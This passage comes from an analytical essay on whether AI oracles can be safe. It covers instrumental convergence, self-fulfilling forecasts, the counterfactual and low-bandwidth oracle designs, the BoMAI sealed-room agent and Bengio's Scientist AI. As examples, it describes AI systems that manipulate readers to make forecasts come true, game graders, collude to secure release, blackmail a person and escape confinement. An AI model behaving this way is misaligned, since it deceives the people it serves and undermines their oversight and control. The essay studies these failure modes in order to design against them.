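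Bensinger himself thinks the author of a plan matters. In the discussion under *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he says humanity should at least try a huge project to reach whole-brain emulation without AGI, though he considers it a desperate move. He believes the main obstacle is a lack of time rather than a lack of superhuman intelligence. He would hardly recommend this project if he expected every plan for emulation to kill everyone. His argument is best read as a warning about plans from a source that nobody has managed to direct toward harmless plans.

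### Does the danger come from how the AI chooses?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, wrote his doctoral thesis on where instrumental convergence comes from. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026), he says that Bensinger's argument concerns a different idea, which he calls success-conditioned convergence. This is the claim that most plans that achieve a given hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Turner argues that both this claim and instrumental convergence depend on assumptions about how an AI chooses what to do. Anyone who says "most plans" has to weight the plans somehow, and the weighting is a claim about which plans an AI is likely to pick.

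Turner compares two AIs that face the same world and the same possible plans. One chooses the plan with the highest chance of success, and the other chooses the safe plan with the highest chance of success. Suppose the best plan overall has a 90 per cent chance of success and the best safe plan has an 80 per cent chance. The world determines this gap of ten percentage points, which Turner calls the alignment tax, but the AI's way of choosing determines whether it accepts the lower chance. The task alone accounts for the danger only if no safe plan exists, and Turner notes that Bensinger does not claim this.

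Turner is right that the danger depends on who or what chooses the plan. But he assumes for the sake of argument that the second AI judges safety correctly, and Bensinger's complaint is that nobody knows how to build such an AI. Turner says he isn't arguing that transformative AI is safe.

One commenter under Turner's essay defended counting plans with a physics example. Two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door. Whoever closes the door will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements are that uneven. In principle, a very fast device could succeed by tracking the particles and moving the door to let them through in one direction only. But the number of arrangements is still a good explanation of why an ordinary person fails. The commenter was unsure whether AI is like this and thought Turner had not settled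 the question.

Closing a door does nothing to sort the particles, but developers train an AI to make some outputs more likely than others. Counting is a good guide only if that training makes little difference to the plans that matter most.

Turner has also criticised a common model of planning AI in which one part proposes plans, another part grades them, and the proposer is optimised only for the grade. He compares the proposer to a child who wants only to do whatever his mother would rate as good behaviour. At first this child acts like one who wants to behave well, but as he grows cleverer, he finds ways to get a high rating without behaving well. The more plans such an AI considers, the more likely its top-rated plan is one the grader has badly overrated.

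This matters for oracles because a natural request is "give us the plan we would rate highest". Turner thinks designers can avoid that kind of search. They can use grades during training to give an AI the goal they intend, without building one that searches for high grades. He accepts that such an AI could still go wrong in other ways. Developers would also need to tell the two kinds of AI apart before they become powerful. Bensinger writes that people do not know how to look inside a powerful AI and confirm that it represents the intended goal.

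### Designs don't take actions

Much of Bensinger's argument does not apply when people ask an oracle for a design instead of a plan. Instrumental convergence concerns actions, such as gathering resources or removing rivals, and a molecule or circuit diagram contains no such steps. An AI that can output only chemical structures cannot write a plan that begins with taking over power stations.

A random draw from working designs could still be harmful. A compound picked at random from all those that kill tumour cells in a dish would probably also poison a patient, as bleach would. But it would mainly harm the people who took it, and tests on animals and a few volunteers would normally reveal the harm, unless a hostile designer had hidden it. A plan of the kind Bensinger describes could not be tested this way, because it includes steps to stop people from interfering.

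His first reason carries over best. Knowledge that can solve a very hard problem can often also be used to do something terrible, whether or not there is any plan to seize resources. Building a design may also take land, energy and rare materials, but the people who build it decide how to get them.

A design is more like a plan when the designed object acts by itself, as a program or a virus does. The design then determines in advance what the object will do, so Bensinger's reasons apply to its behaviour almost as they would to a written plan.

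He has another argument that applies even to passive designs. In the follow-up, he says that scientific work requires an AI to spend most of its effort on the few questions that matter out of an enormous number. He argues that an AI this strategic about its own thoughts will be hard to keep from being strategic about the outside world. If that is true, people have good reason to distrust an AI that can produce great designs. But the argument is about the designer, and the same molecule would have the same effects if a trusted chemist had drawn it.

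*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) shows how a design tool can cause harm without a hostile designer. The researchers used a model that proposed molecules as possible medicines and normally penalised toxicity. When they changed its scoring to reward toxicity instead, within hours it generated thousands of molecules that scored as highly toxic, including known chemical weapons.

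The team made none of these molecules, and a high predicted toxicity does not show that anyone could produce a compound or use it as a weapon. But the experiment required neither superhuman intelligence nor an AI with its own goals. The researchers asked for something harmful and got it, which is nearly the opposite of Bensinger's case, where people ask for something good and harm comes with it. The tool's usual scoring was designed to find medicines, so the danger depended on the person who set the score.

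### Why would danger begin at the useful level?

Most of this debate concerns tasks that are "sufficiently" hard, and nobody says exactly how hard that is. In the comments under Raemon's post, Richard Ngo suggested testing the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster and writing a Shakespeare-level poem to solving the Riemann Hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, solving alignment and taking over the galaxy.

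The argument has the same structure for chess, curing cancer, and the galaxy. It clearly fails for chess, because programs that beat grandmasters have existed for decades and are harmless. Ngo was willing to grant that it works for the galaxy, but he asked what makes curing cancer dangerous when chess is not.

A user called DaemonicSigil answered that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. A safe system could probably settle the Riemann Hypothesis, which is hard but isolated, whereas founding a billion-dollar company is hard and involves the real world at every step. Ngo asked why the danger should begin there rather than with tasks half or ten times as difficult. DaemonicSigil admitted that nobody knows the threshold but thought some tasks must lie above it, because an AI that can bring a new product into a crowded market has to outwit its competitors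 and could then easily realise that it can outwit people in general.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave a different reason why chess programs are safe. Programmers can describe every legal move and let the program search only among those. If someone told a very capable general AI to become the best at chess, it might gather resources or even get rid of its opponents. Ngo agreed, but he wanted to know what the *first* AI able to do each task would be like. He said Mowshowitz's example was little evidence about that, because such a capable AI would be dangerous whatever task people gave it.

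Ngo pointed out that humans became able to dominate the planet well before any of them solved the Riemann Hypothesis, because human intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. An AI could instead become able to solve such problems before it could dominate the planet. He hoped that the first AIs to do groundbreaking science would be much worse at taking over the world than at science, even if they were not narrow by the standards of the time. He noted that Yudkowsky did not share this hope.

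An AI wrote OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts without taking over the world, which is roughly what Ngo hoped for. But mathematics is the most isolated of the hard tasks on his list, so this result is weak evidence about biology or business.

A task's difficulty probably affects both quantities in the earlier calculation. A moderately hard task has many solutions that need no great power, so a smaller share of its working plans should be harmful. People can also judge more of those plans correctly, so training is more likely to favour the harmless ones. This helps people who want a transformative result, because they can keep to moderately hard questions. People who want a pivotal act have less choice, because they must solve one particular, very hard task and need the danger to begin above that level. Neither Ngo nor his critics had a way to find out where the danger begins without building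 the AI.

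## Can a world-changing plan be written down in advance?

Bensinger's argument assumes that an oracle could produce a complete plan for something as hard as whole-brain emulation. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, doubted that anyone could write such a plan. In a comment on Raemon's post about searching for a cancer cure, he argued that the world is too large and unpredictable to plan every step in advance. An oracle would therefore either fail or return something that brings back the original safety problem.

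### Four possible outputs

Soares asks readers to imagine a scientist who runs a series of biological experiments, thinking about each result before she chooses the next experiment. To replace her with written instructions, a planner would have to list what to do after every possible sequence of results, and that list soon becomes too long to store. It would also take too long to write, because a surprising result often makes a scientist rethink her concepts. The planner would have to do that rethinking in advance for every possible surprise, including the many that never happen.

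What Soares calls a "reasoner" avoids this work by thinking only about the results that actually occur. The plan "Do some science and digest the results" is very short only because whoever follows it does nearly all the thinking.

He concludes that an oracle can respond to a request for a really hard plan in only four ways:

1. It finds no plan.
2. It runs out of memory and time.
3. It returns a plan that involves running a reasoner in real time.
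4. It asks for a stream of observations and answers each one with a single action, which people will usually be unable to understand.

In the first two cases, the oracle is "about as useful as a rock". In the third, people have to make sure that the reasoner has the right goals, which is the problem they hoped to avoid by building an oracle. In the fourth, the oracle is effectively an agent, since it repeatedly observes and chooses moves, which people carry out even though they can't see the purpose. Soares thinks that calling it an "oracle" then only reassures them.

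It is also unclear where a reasoner that could produce the third output would come from. Soares doubts that an oracle could describe an AI with clear, trustworthy goals when human researchers have not managed to. He expects AIs to be capable of enormous damage well before they can design such a mind. Alex Turner, however, suggested that designing an aligned AI might be only slightly too hard for a small group of people, while gaining power might stay difficult because other people resist. A mediocre AI could then design an aligned AI without being able to gain power. Turner added that he believed this less after writing it down, partly because it relied on several independent details.

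*Tools want to become agents* reaches the third output with a shorter argument. A realistic plan has to make good use of its owner's resources, and the most capable of these may be the AI itself. So the best plan a tool AI can find might be to let the AI act.

### How quickly the branches multiply

Suppose each experiment has four possible results, and the right next step depends on all the results so far. A plan for *n* experiments then has 4^*n* branches. Ten experiments give about a million branches, and thirty give about 10^18, which would take more than 36 billion years to read at one per second. But the project will follow only one branch, so a team that returns to the oracle after each result needs to ask just thirty questions.

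This calculation assumes that every history of results needs its own instruction, which is often false. If the thirty experiments all repeat the same test, and only the number of times each result occurs matters, there are 5,456 possible tallies instead of 10^18 histories. A one-page rule might cover them all. Doctors run some trials this way, deciding in advance when the evidence will be strong enough to stop.

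A commenter called nostalgebraist pointed out that an instruction to "make an observation, then apply this function to it" is far shorter than a table listing a response to every sequence of observations. The function may be as simple as a thermostat's or as complicated as a scientist's judgment. People need to worry about its goals only as it gets closer to a scientist's judgment.

Soares later agreed that a plan can be compressed to some degree without a full reasoner, and said he had oversimplified. He still wanted to know how a plan became short enough to write down, what thinking happens when people carry it out, and why that thinking would lead to a good outcome.

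Some plans hardly branch. Soares conceded that people might cure cancer through a huge amount of fast trial and error. An oracle could name 10,000 compounds for laboratories to test in any order, and the length of the plan would grow only in proportion to the number of compounds. A design also avoids branching, because the oracle does its searching before it answers and then describes one finished object. This works only if the oracle can predict how the object will behave.

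This exception covers much of what people hope to get from a transformative oracle, such as cures, crops and materials. Soares knew of no pivotal act that looked as easy as these. The people who run dangerous AI projects would change their behaviour when they learned about a plan, which makes such a plan harder to write in advance than instructions for making a compound.

### Could a book beat a chess champion?

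Soares also illustrated his argument with chess, where nobody can list all the moves at the start of a game because the opponent's possible replies multiply too quickly. Several readers then debated whether a book of advice could work instead.

Richard Korzekwa thought instructions short enough to read might give him better than even odds of beating one particular expert at least once, by exploiting the expert's unnoticed habits. A casual player called ShardPhoenix disagreed. Strong players calculate many moves ahead and judge positions by experience, and a beginner following written rules to do this would take hours over each move.

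Rafael Harth and Martin Randall discussed the extreme case, in which a beginner has the best possible book and plays Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. Randall expected Carlsen to win easily, because Carlsen would still calculate faster and the beginner would struggle to choose when two good principles conflicted. Harth replied that people have put enormous effort into playing chess well but much less into distilling it for learners. A perfect book might introduce a hundred new concepts as useful as "pressure" or "development", which would let a reader see at a glance what more experienced players miss.

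Harth also suggested that if the book's author could predict Carlsen exactly, half a page of moves would be enough to beat him. Randall answered that Carlsen's moves depend on his mood and his recent games. He then searched game records for an opening in which Black's replies were especially predictable. After six moves, the chance that Black had made every expected reply was about 20 per cent, and a typical game lasts about thirty moves. Even if each reply were 98 per cent predictable, Black would follow a forty-move line only 45 per cent of the time. Harth accepted that memorised lines would fail, and that whatever else the book taught would not be enough to beat Carlsen.

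Carlsen is also particularly hard to beat with a prepared plan. Jon Ludvig Hammer, his assistant in the 2013 title match, thinks Carlsen's style depends on getting opponents away from the moves they have prepared, according to the London Review of Books' *The Grandmaster*. Rival companies and governments could similarly respond to a strategic plan with moves it doesn't cover.

Randall had thought that even a perfect book would speed up an average reader's learning only modestly, because the reader's own ability was the main limit. In the thread, Gwern pointed him to "machine teaching", the study of which examples teach a learner fastest. For instance, a learner can find a straight boundary line from two well-chosen points, but may need many more if the points are random. Randall had not known of these results and said he no longer disagreed with Harth and Korzekwa, though Gwern had warned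 that the results might have no practical use.

Teaching matters here because a good textbook, unlike a plan, leaves people better able to decide for themselves what to do. Randall noted that an oracle able to write a book that greatly improved chess players might also write one that did the same for AI safety researchers. These researchers could deal with surprises without going back to the oracle and test the new ideas on problems they had already solved. But nobody in the thread had evidence of how much human learners could gain, since results about simple algorithms may not carry over to people. A misaligned oracle could also mislead readers effectively through a book that changed how they think.

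### People as the reasoner

The third output is less worrying if the reasoner is a group of people. Large projects usually start with incomplete plans. A director asks engineers to build an engine, test it and fix whatever breaks, and the engineers work out how. They could ask an oracle for a suggestion, test it, report the result and ask again. Randall described the chess version as a plan to make one move, look at the board and then ask for another plan.

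This is close to Soares's fourth output, and differs from it only if people understand each answer. When an oracle suggests an experiment, a biologist can often see which hypothesis it tests and which result would count against that hypothesis. She then does part of the reasoning herself, rather than merely carrying out the suggestion as one of Bensinger's "actuators".

Asking an oracle repeatedly leaves several choices to people. They pick each question, and they can reject an answer, ask for alternatives, or stop halfway and keep what they have learned. They also find out early if the oracle's predictions are wrong, whereas a team that follows a complete plan may discover this only after an irreversible step.

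However, a long series of answers gives the oracle many chances to steer the project. If it chooses one of four possible experiments each time, thirty answers select one path out of about 10^18. The team might approve every suggestion on its merits and still reach an outcome it would never have agreed to. It could reduce this risk by asking for several options and choosing among them, or by putting each question to a fresh copy of the oracle with no memory of earlier answers. Using fresh copies is an imperfect precaution, because the team has to describe its earlier results to them, and copies with the same goals may push in the same direction.

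Even a single innocent-looking suggestion can be part of a scheme. In an example from Randall, an oracle looking for the most reliable way to beat a grandmaster tells the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster takes the question as a threat to reveal an affair and tries to lose gracefully. Richard Ngo replied that an AI would win more often if it schemed like this, but that it can play very good chess without scheming. Training an AI to play very well therefore need not produce one that schemes.

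Paul Christiano has proposed something similar to repeated questioning. Raemon describes it as using machine learning to help a person, in effect, think for longer about a problem. One objection is that a system that helps with anything important must already be able to search for good plans, so its makers would have to solve the hard problem first. This objection is weaker if the questions are small enough for people to judge the answers, but smaller questions require more rounds of questioning.

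### The pressure to remove the person

In his 2016 essay on tool AIs, Gwern argues that people will not stay in the loop for long because they slow it down. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if people take half the time, the process can become at most twice as fast. As the AI improves, people account for more of the remaining time, so a company gains more by removing them.

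This gain depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose an experiment takes fourteen days and a team then spends one day discussing the result with an oracle. If an agent replaced the team and decided instantly, each round would take fourteen days instead of fifteen, a saving of about 7 per cent. Suppose instead that a software test takes one minute and a programmer spends nine minutes on the result. An agent that decided instantly would make the work ten times faster. The pressure to use agents is therefore much stronger in programming or share trading than in laboratories and clinical trials, where people already wait for cells to grow or patients to recover.

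People may also stop improving the result. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mainly chose among moves that the program suggested. By about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games. Overseers can lose their skills too, as drivers can when they follow satellite navigation without thinking.

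Gwern's second main claim is that agents will be not only faster but also more intelligent, since they can choose what to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action except to answer, so with enough data the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

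This second claim is less of a problem for oracles than it appears, because many of the "actions" in the essay happen inside the AI or during its training, such as deciding which part of an image to examine or which examples to study. Developers can allow all of these and still build a system that only answers questions. AlphaGo's practice games, for example, took place on a simulated board and affected nothing outside it. But no simulator of biology or politics is as accurate as a simulated Go board, so an AI that never acts in those fields may learn about them more slowly than one that does.

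### How engineers used AI in 2026

Software engineering has moved in the direction Gwern predicted. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes how, from 2021 to 2023, programs suggested a line or a function and a programmer had to accept each suggestion. That was close to using an oracle. Since 2024, coding agents have broken tasks into steps, used tools and delivered complete programs. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this is happening because agents make business sense and users want them.

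People still intervene in the process, but at a higher level. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of 48 studies, finds that they now put their effort into defining tasks, splitting them up and reviewing large pieces of finished work. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) calls this arrangement "delegated execution under human supervision".

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints an Anthropic study of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic attributes the growing autonomy partly to improvements in the product, so this doesn't show that intervening less caused the success.

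Outside users have also loosened their control. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Experienced users do so in over 40 per cent according to jc-aiwiki, and over 50 per cent according to the newsletter Latent Space. But Latent Space also reports that experienced users interrupt the agent almost twice as often as new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. That may be a sensible way to manage an agent, but it gives up an oracle's main safeguard, that nothing happens until a person decides to do it.

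The agent's longest runs grew from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January, although Anthropic says they became somewhat shorter afterwards. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them.

The trend is less clear outside coding. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found slightly more collaborative use, in which the AI complements a person's work, than three months earlier. According to PPC Land, collaborative use rose from 52 to 53 per cent of conversations on Anthropic's chat service. This may be partly because coding is moving from the chat service to the API, through which programs call the model directly. The Decoder notes that Claude Code accounts for a growing share of API use. In September 2025, Anthropic had found that 77 per cent of business uses of the API followed automation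 patterns, compared with about half of chat uses.

Mathematicians can still work with something closer to an oracle, as they do when they read the manuscripts written by OpenAI's model. The time spent reading does little harm, because nobody urgently needs the next theorem.

Programmers have unusually strong reasons to prefer agents, because they can test code in seconds and undo most mistakes. Their choices are therefore good evidence that people will hand over control when doing so is easy and low-risk, but weak evidence about drug research or government. Gwern also accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents.

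A slower method can still produce a transformative result, as long as enough people keep using it. But a pivotal act has a deadline, because rival developers, who may be using agents, could catch up within the two years that *AGI Ruin* predicts. If the leading developer spent a week on each round with its oracle, thirty rounds would take about seven months, but three hundred would take almost six years.

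## Can reading an answer do harm?

If a team asks an oracle three hundred questions, each answer can change what the team does next. An oracle trained to be accurate may have an incentive to exploit this, because publishing a forecast can help make it true.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose an oracle must forecast a company's share price one month ahead. Its makers give it 100 points, minus one point for every dollar of error. A share costs $100 today. If the oracle forecasts $100, investors carry on as usual, and the price ends at either $90 or $110 with equal probability. The forecast is off by $10 either way, so the oracle scores 90.

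Now suppose the oracle forecasts a share price of $0. The company's lenders read the forecast, fear a bankruptcy and demand their money back. In 99 cases out of 100 the company fails and the oracle scores 100. In the remaining case the company survives with its shares at $60, and the oracle scores 40. Its average score is 99.4, so an oracle that maximises its score will forecast a bankruptcy that would not otherwise have happened.

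The oracle in this invented example predicts bankruptcy only because that forecast earns more points. Bankruptcy is easier to predict than a month of ordinary trading. In general, this kind of scoring favours the most predictable of the outcomes that a forecast can bring about.

An oracle trained only on old prices, which its forecasts could not affect, might never learn this. The risk is greater if its makers keep training it on forecasts that investors read, or if it can predict how its readers will react.

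### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed two designs that remove or limit the opportunity to profit from influence. Their counterfactual oracle earns points only when nobody reads its answer. It works in four steps:

1. The oracle writes an answer, and a machine seals it.
2. A random device decides, with probability *p*, to erase the answer before anyone sees it.
3. If the device erases the answer, an automatic scorer keeps a hidden copy, waits for the true outcome and awards points for accuracy.
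4. If the device does not erase the answer, people read it and use it, and the oracle gets zero points whatever happens.

Let *E* be 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 if it does not, and let *S* be the score for accuracy. The reward is

*R* = *E* × *S*

and the expected reward for a given answer is

*p* × (average *S* if nobody reads the answer) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

Readers can affect the world only in the second case, where the reward is always zero, so the oracle gains no reward by influencing them. When the device erases an answer, people learn only that it was erased, and the erasure looks the same whatever the oracle wrote.

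In the share-price example, the two forecasts score as follows.

| Forecast | Average score if investors read it | Average score if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 90 | 90 |
| $0 | 99.4 | 0 |

An ordinary oracle does best in the middle column by forecasting $0. A counterfactual oracle can earn points only in the right-hand column, so it forecasts $100. If *p* is one in ten, its expected reward is 9 points for the honest forecast of $100 and 0 for forecasting $0. A smaller *p* scales down both rewards equally and doesn't change which forecast is better, so the makers can erase very few answers and read the rest.

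The design requires episodic tasks, in which the oracle optimizes only for its reward on the current question. Otherwise it could use an answer that people read today to get easier questions tomorrow. The oracle must also be unable to influence the random device or leak its answer another way. If several oracles run at once, a single draw should erase all their answers together, because otherwise an answer that people read from one oracle could make another's erased forecast come true.

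The formula also assumes that the oracle pursues the reward its makers defined. A misaligned oracle might have learned some other goal in training, which could give it a reason to influence readers even though doing so earns no reward.

A counterfactual oracle suits questions whose answers will become known even if nobody reads its output, such as the result of a planned experiment. It cannot forecast the effects of its own advice, because it always predicts what would happen if nobody received that advice.

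People could still ask ambitious questions, such as asking the oracle to predict the report that a team of biologists will publish in five years. If the device erases the answer, the team does the work and the scorer compares the two texts. Otherwise, people get the report five years early. The oracle would only save time, but a five-year lead in many fields at once could be transformative. It could also be dangerous if a hostile AI would have written the report had the answer been erased, because an accurate oracle would reproduce that AI's text.

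### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke's second design lets the oracle earn points for answers that people read, but makes it choose from a short fixed list. People write the list and check beforehand that every answer is safe to read. The oracle can then influence them only by choosing among those answers.

This limits what even a misaligned oracle can do, so the design is closer to passively safe than the counterfactual oracle is. But a short answer can still be self-fulfilling. If the list contained only "bankrupt" and "not bankrupt", the oracle could ruin the company in the earlier example with a single bit. The list is safe only if people can cope with any answer on it, including a wrong one.

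Combining short answers into a longer one may be harmful even if each short answer is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rorke consider a team that trusts a list of 32 messages, each up to 5 bits long, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. The team could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the other 5, but it has checked only the 32 messages, not all 1,024 pairs. If the team can judge the first half only after seeing the second, both oracles could gain by contributing to a message that leads people to release them.

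The arrangement works if the team can verify the first half without the second, reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second oracle. The best questions for a low-bandwidth oracle therefore split into small parts that people can check one at a time. For example, an engineer looking for a fault in a machine could ask which of eight components to inspect, check that one and then ask again.

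### How many bits does a design need?

A choice among 8 options carries 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A hundred such choices carry 300 bits. Specifying a protein of 200 amino acids takes about 864 bits, so about 10^170 sequences would still be possible after those hundred choices.

The team could ask 288 questions instead, which would provide 864 bits. But the answers would fail the test in the previous section, because nobody can tell whether the first few units of a protein are right without knowing the rest. The team would have to accept all 288 answers without checking them and build the protein they specified. A protein is also a fairly small design, and a new engine or computer program would usually need many more bits.

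The figure of 864 bits overstates the difficulty if many sequences would work. If one random sequence in a billion does the job, an ordinary computer could generate a list of a billion random sequences, and the oracle could point to a good one with only 30 bits. Nobody could examine the whole list beforehand, but generating it at random would provide some protection. If only one sequence in 10^15 both did the job and concealed a danger, the list would have about a one-in-a-million chance of containing such a sequence.

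This method fails when working designs are very rare. If one sequence in 10^50 works, no computer could write out a list long enough to contain one. Working versions are likely to be rarer for more ambitious designs, so the safest formats exclude most of the designs that people would want from a very capable oracle. In these formats, the oracle can only choose among candidates that people or simple programs can produce.

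A counterfactual oracle can write long answers, but its makers have to score a design without letting it affect anyone. An automatic laboratory could build and test an erased design, but the design would then affect the world through the laboratory, which is the kind of influence the erasure was meant to prevent.

### An agent in a sealed room

A different approach lets the AI write anything, has a person read it, and ends the task before that person can act on it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a version called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. "Myopic" means the AI plans only a short way ahead.

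BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn nothing. BoMAI maximises only its reward for the current episode. That reward is already final by the time BoMAI could affect the outside world through the operator, so gaining power outside the room would not increase it.

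The paper points out a flaw in this reasoning. BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it might conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the one the operator typed. The two have always been equal, so BoMAI cannot tell from experience which one is its reward. But if it concludes that its reward is the stored number, it could gain by getting the operator to arrange for someone to alter the memory later.

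To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. Each model's starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it uses then and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, needing ten extra cells cuts a model's starting weight to about a thousandth. They assume that a model needs extra memory if outside events affect the reward, because it has to track those events during the episode. If only events in the room affect the reward, the model can compute outside events after the episode ends.

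Given this assumption, they prove that BoMAI eventually becomes "unambitious" and stays that way with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. They also prove that it will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions during training.

Both proofs concern the long run, and the authors offer only informal reasons to expect good behaviour before then. They also call BoMAI "wildly intractable", because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives. BoMAI therefore shows that a capable AI with no use for outside power is possible in theory, under certain assumptions, but nobody could build it.

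BoMAI's answers may also be systematically wrong. The operator rewards solutions that seem right, so BoMAI learns to be convincing, and it is correct only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. The authors do not think this is very dangerous, because people can learn from each failure. When a solution fails, a better-informed team can return to BoMAI, hear a new proposal and then ask for the best argument against it.

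That is reasonable for a new material that people can test in small amounts. It is less reassuring for a pivotal act, which may allow only one attempt. BoMAI would have no incentive to make its plan harmful, but its only incentive to make the plan harmless would come from what the operator notices before the door opens.

The sealed room and the erased answer both remove the reward for influence by scoring the answer without letting anyone act on it. The drawback is that acting on an answer is often the only way to find out whether it is any good. The operator can bring test results into the next episode and BoMAI can learn from them, but it is never rewarded for the success of its earlier advice.

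### Scientist AI and LawZero

Michael Cohen, the lead author of the BoMAI paper, also contributed to a later proposal led by machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world. One part would propose theories to explain the data it has seen, and the other would answer questions by estimating how likely something is, given those theories. Both parts would keep track of their uncertainty.

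Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for a Scientist AI. It could speed up research in fields such as medicine, help researchers build still more intelligent AIs safely, and act as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. They argue that it could design good experiments from its predictions alone, without being an agent.

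The Scientist AI proposal addresses self-fulfilling forecasts by having people ask what would happen in an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no effect on anything else. An election forecast would then leave out the effect of publishing the forecast. A second copy of the AI could withhold any answer that would influence the world in an unacceptable way.

This resembles the counterfactual oracle, but its answers can't be tested the same way. The oracle's erasing device creates real cases in which nobody reads the answer, so the makers can compare those answers with what happens. Nobody can observe a world in which the Scientist AI never existed, so people would have to trust that an AI that predicts the observable world well also answers this imaginary question honestly.

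The authors trust the system mainly because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution, while they cite evidence that it makes current AIs more prone to deception. But real networks only approximate the best solution, and the safety of the approach depends on how their outputs differ from the correct probabilities.

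Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build this system. LawZero's main publication on safety so far is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which makes separate formal cases for accuracy and safety. The safety case relies on "consequence-invariance", the idea that the effects of a prediction should not influence what the system predicts. The paper uses this and other assumptions to derive a bound on the risk.

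The training data matter too. *AI Safety* (2026) says the approach structures the evidence so that the system does not imitate human biases and drives, which may cause some of current AIs' misbehaviour. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the system learns from statements that are demonstrably true or false, such as "humans breathe oxygen" and "the earth is flat".

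LawZero says the safety case addresses the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, but does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. A Scientist AI could therefore satisfy every condition in the paper and still give an accurate answer to someone who intends to cause harm.

In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding for the project. LawZero (2026) says it expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for current AIs, speed up scientific breakthroughs and improve understanding of the risks from AI. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the organisation also plans an office in Berlin and its own computing centre in Canada.

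None of this yet shows what such a system can do. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. A guardrail also requires much less trust than a research assistant. Its risk estimate, rounded to the nearest per cent, carries less than 7 bits, and a program can compare it with a threshold without anyone reading an argument. A research assistant has to provide hypotheses and explanations, which give the AI as much freedom as any other long text. Their safety would depend almost entirely on whether the system really has no goals.

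### A warning from the search for extraterrestrials

All these designs are meant to give an AI little reason or opportunity to influence its readers. If they fail, people may be reading text from a capable and hostile author. Astronomers have considered the same problem with messages from other civilisations.

Hippke and Learned (2018) argue in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* that nobody can make a complex message from space safe with certainty. People could print a simple picture or plain text and study it on paper, where only its meaning could do harm. A longer message might contain large diagrams, equations or compressed data that only a computer could handle. Decompressing the data would mean running instructions written by the sender. Even TeX, which mathematicians use to typeset equations, is a full programming language, so a file of equations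 can contain a malicious program.

Hippke and Learned then imagine a message that contains an AI, which people run on an isolated computer on the Moon with bombs ready to destroy it. This setup closely resembles the machine in Yudkowsky's dialogue. They expect the AI to escape eventually, because the people who talk to it have feelings and make mistakes, and the public might demand its release. If the chance of escape each year stays above some fixed level, escape eventually becomes almost certain. With a 1 per cent chance each year, the AI has a 63 per cent chance of escaping within a century.

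That calculation depends on people keeping the AI running. A team that asks one question and then destroys the machine takes the risk only once. The paper comes from a different field, but its discussion of the imprisoned AI draws partly on the debate about oracles, since it cites earlier work by Armstrong and Bostrom for the claim that an AI could persuade or trick its guards. Its point about decoding is more original and applies to oracles too. A plain-text answer can do harm only through what it leads people to do, while an answer that a computer has to run can do harm before anyone understands it.

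Their conclusion is also much milder than their title suggests. They consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read any message that arrives. Decontamination is impossible only in the sense that nobody can reduce the risk to zero. The makers of an oracle have one advantage over astronomers, because they can restrict its answers to plain text.

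### How persuasive was AI in 2026?

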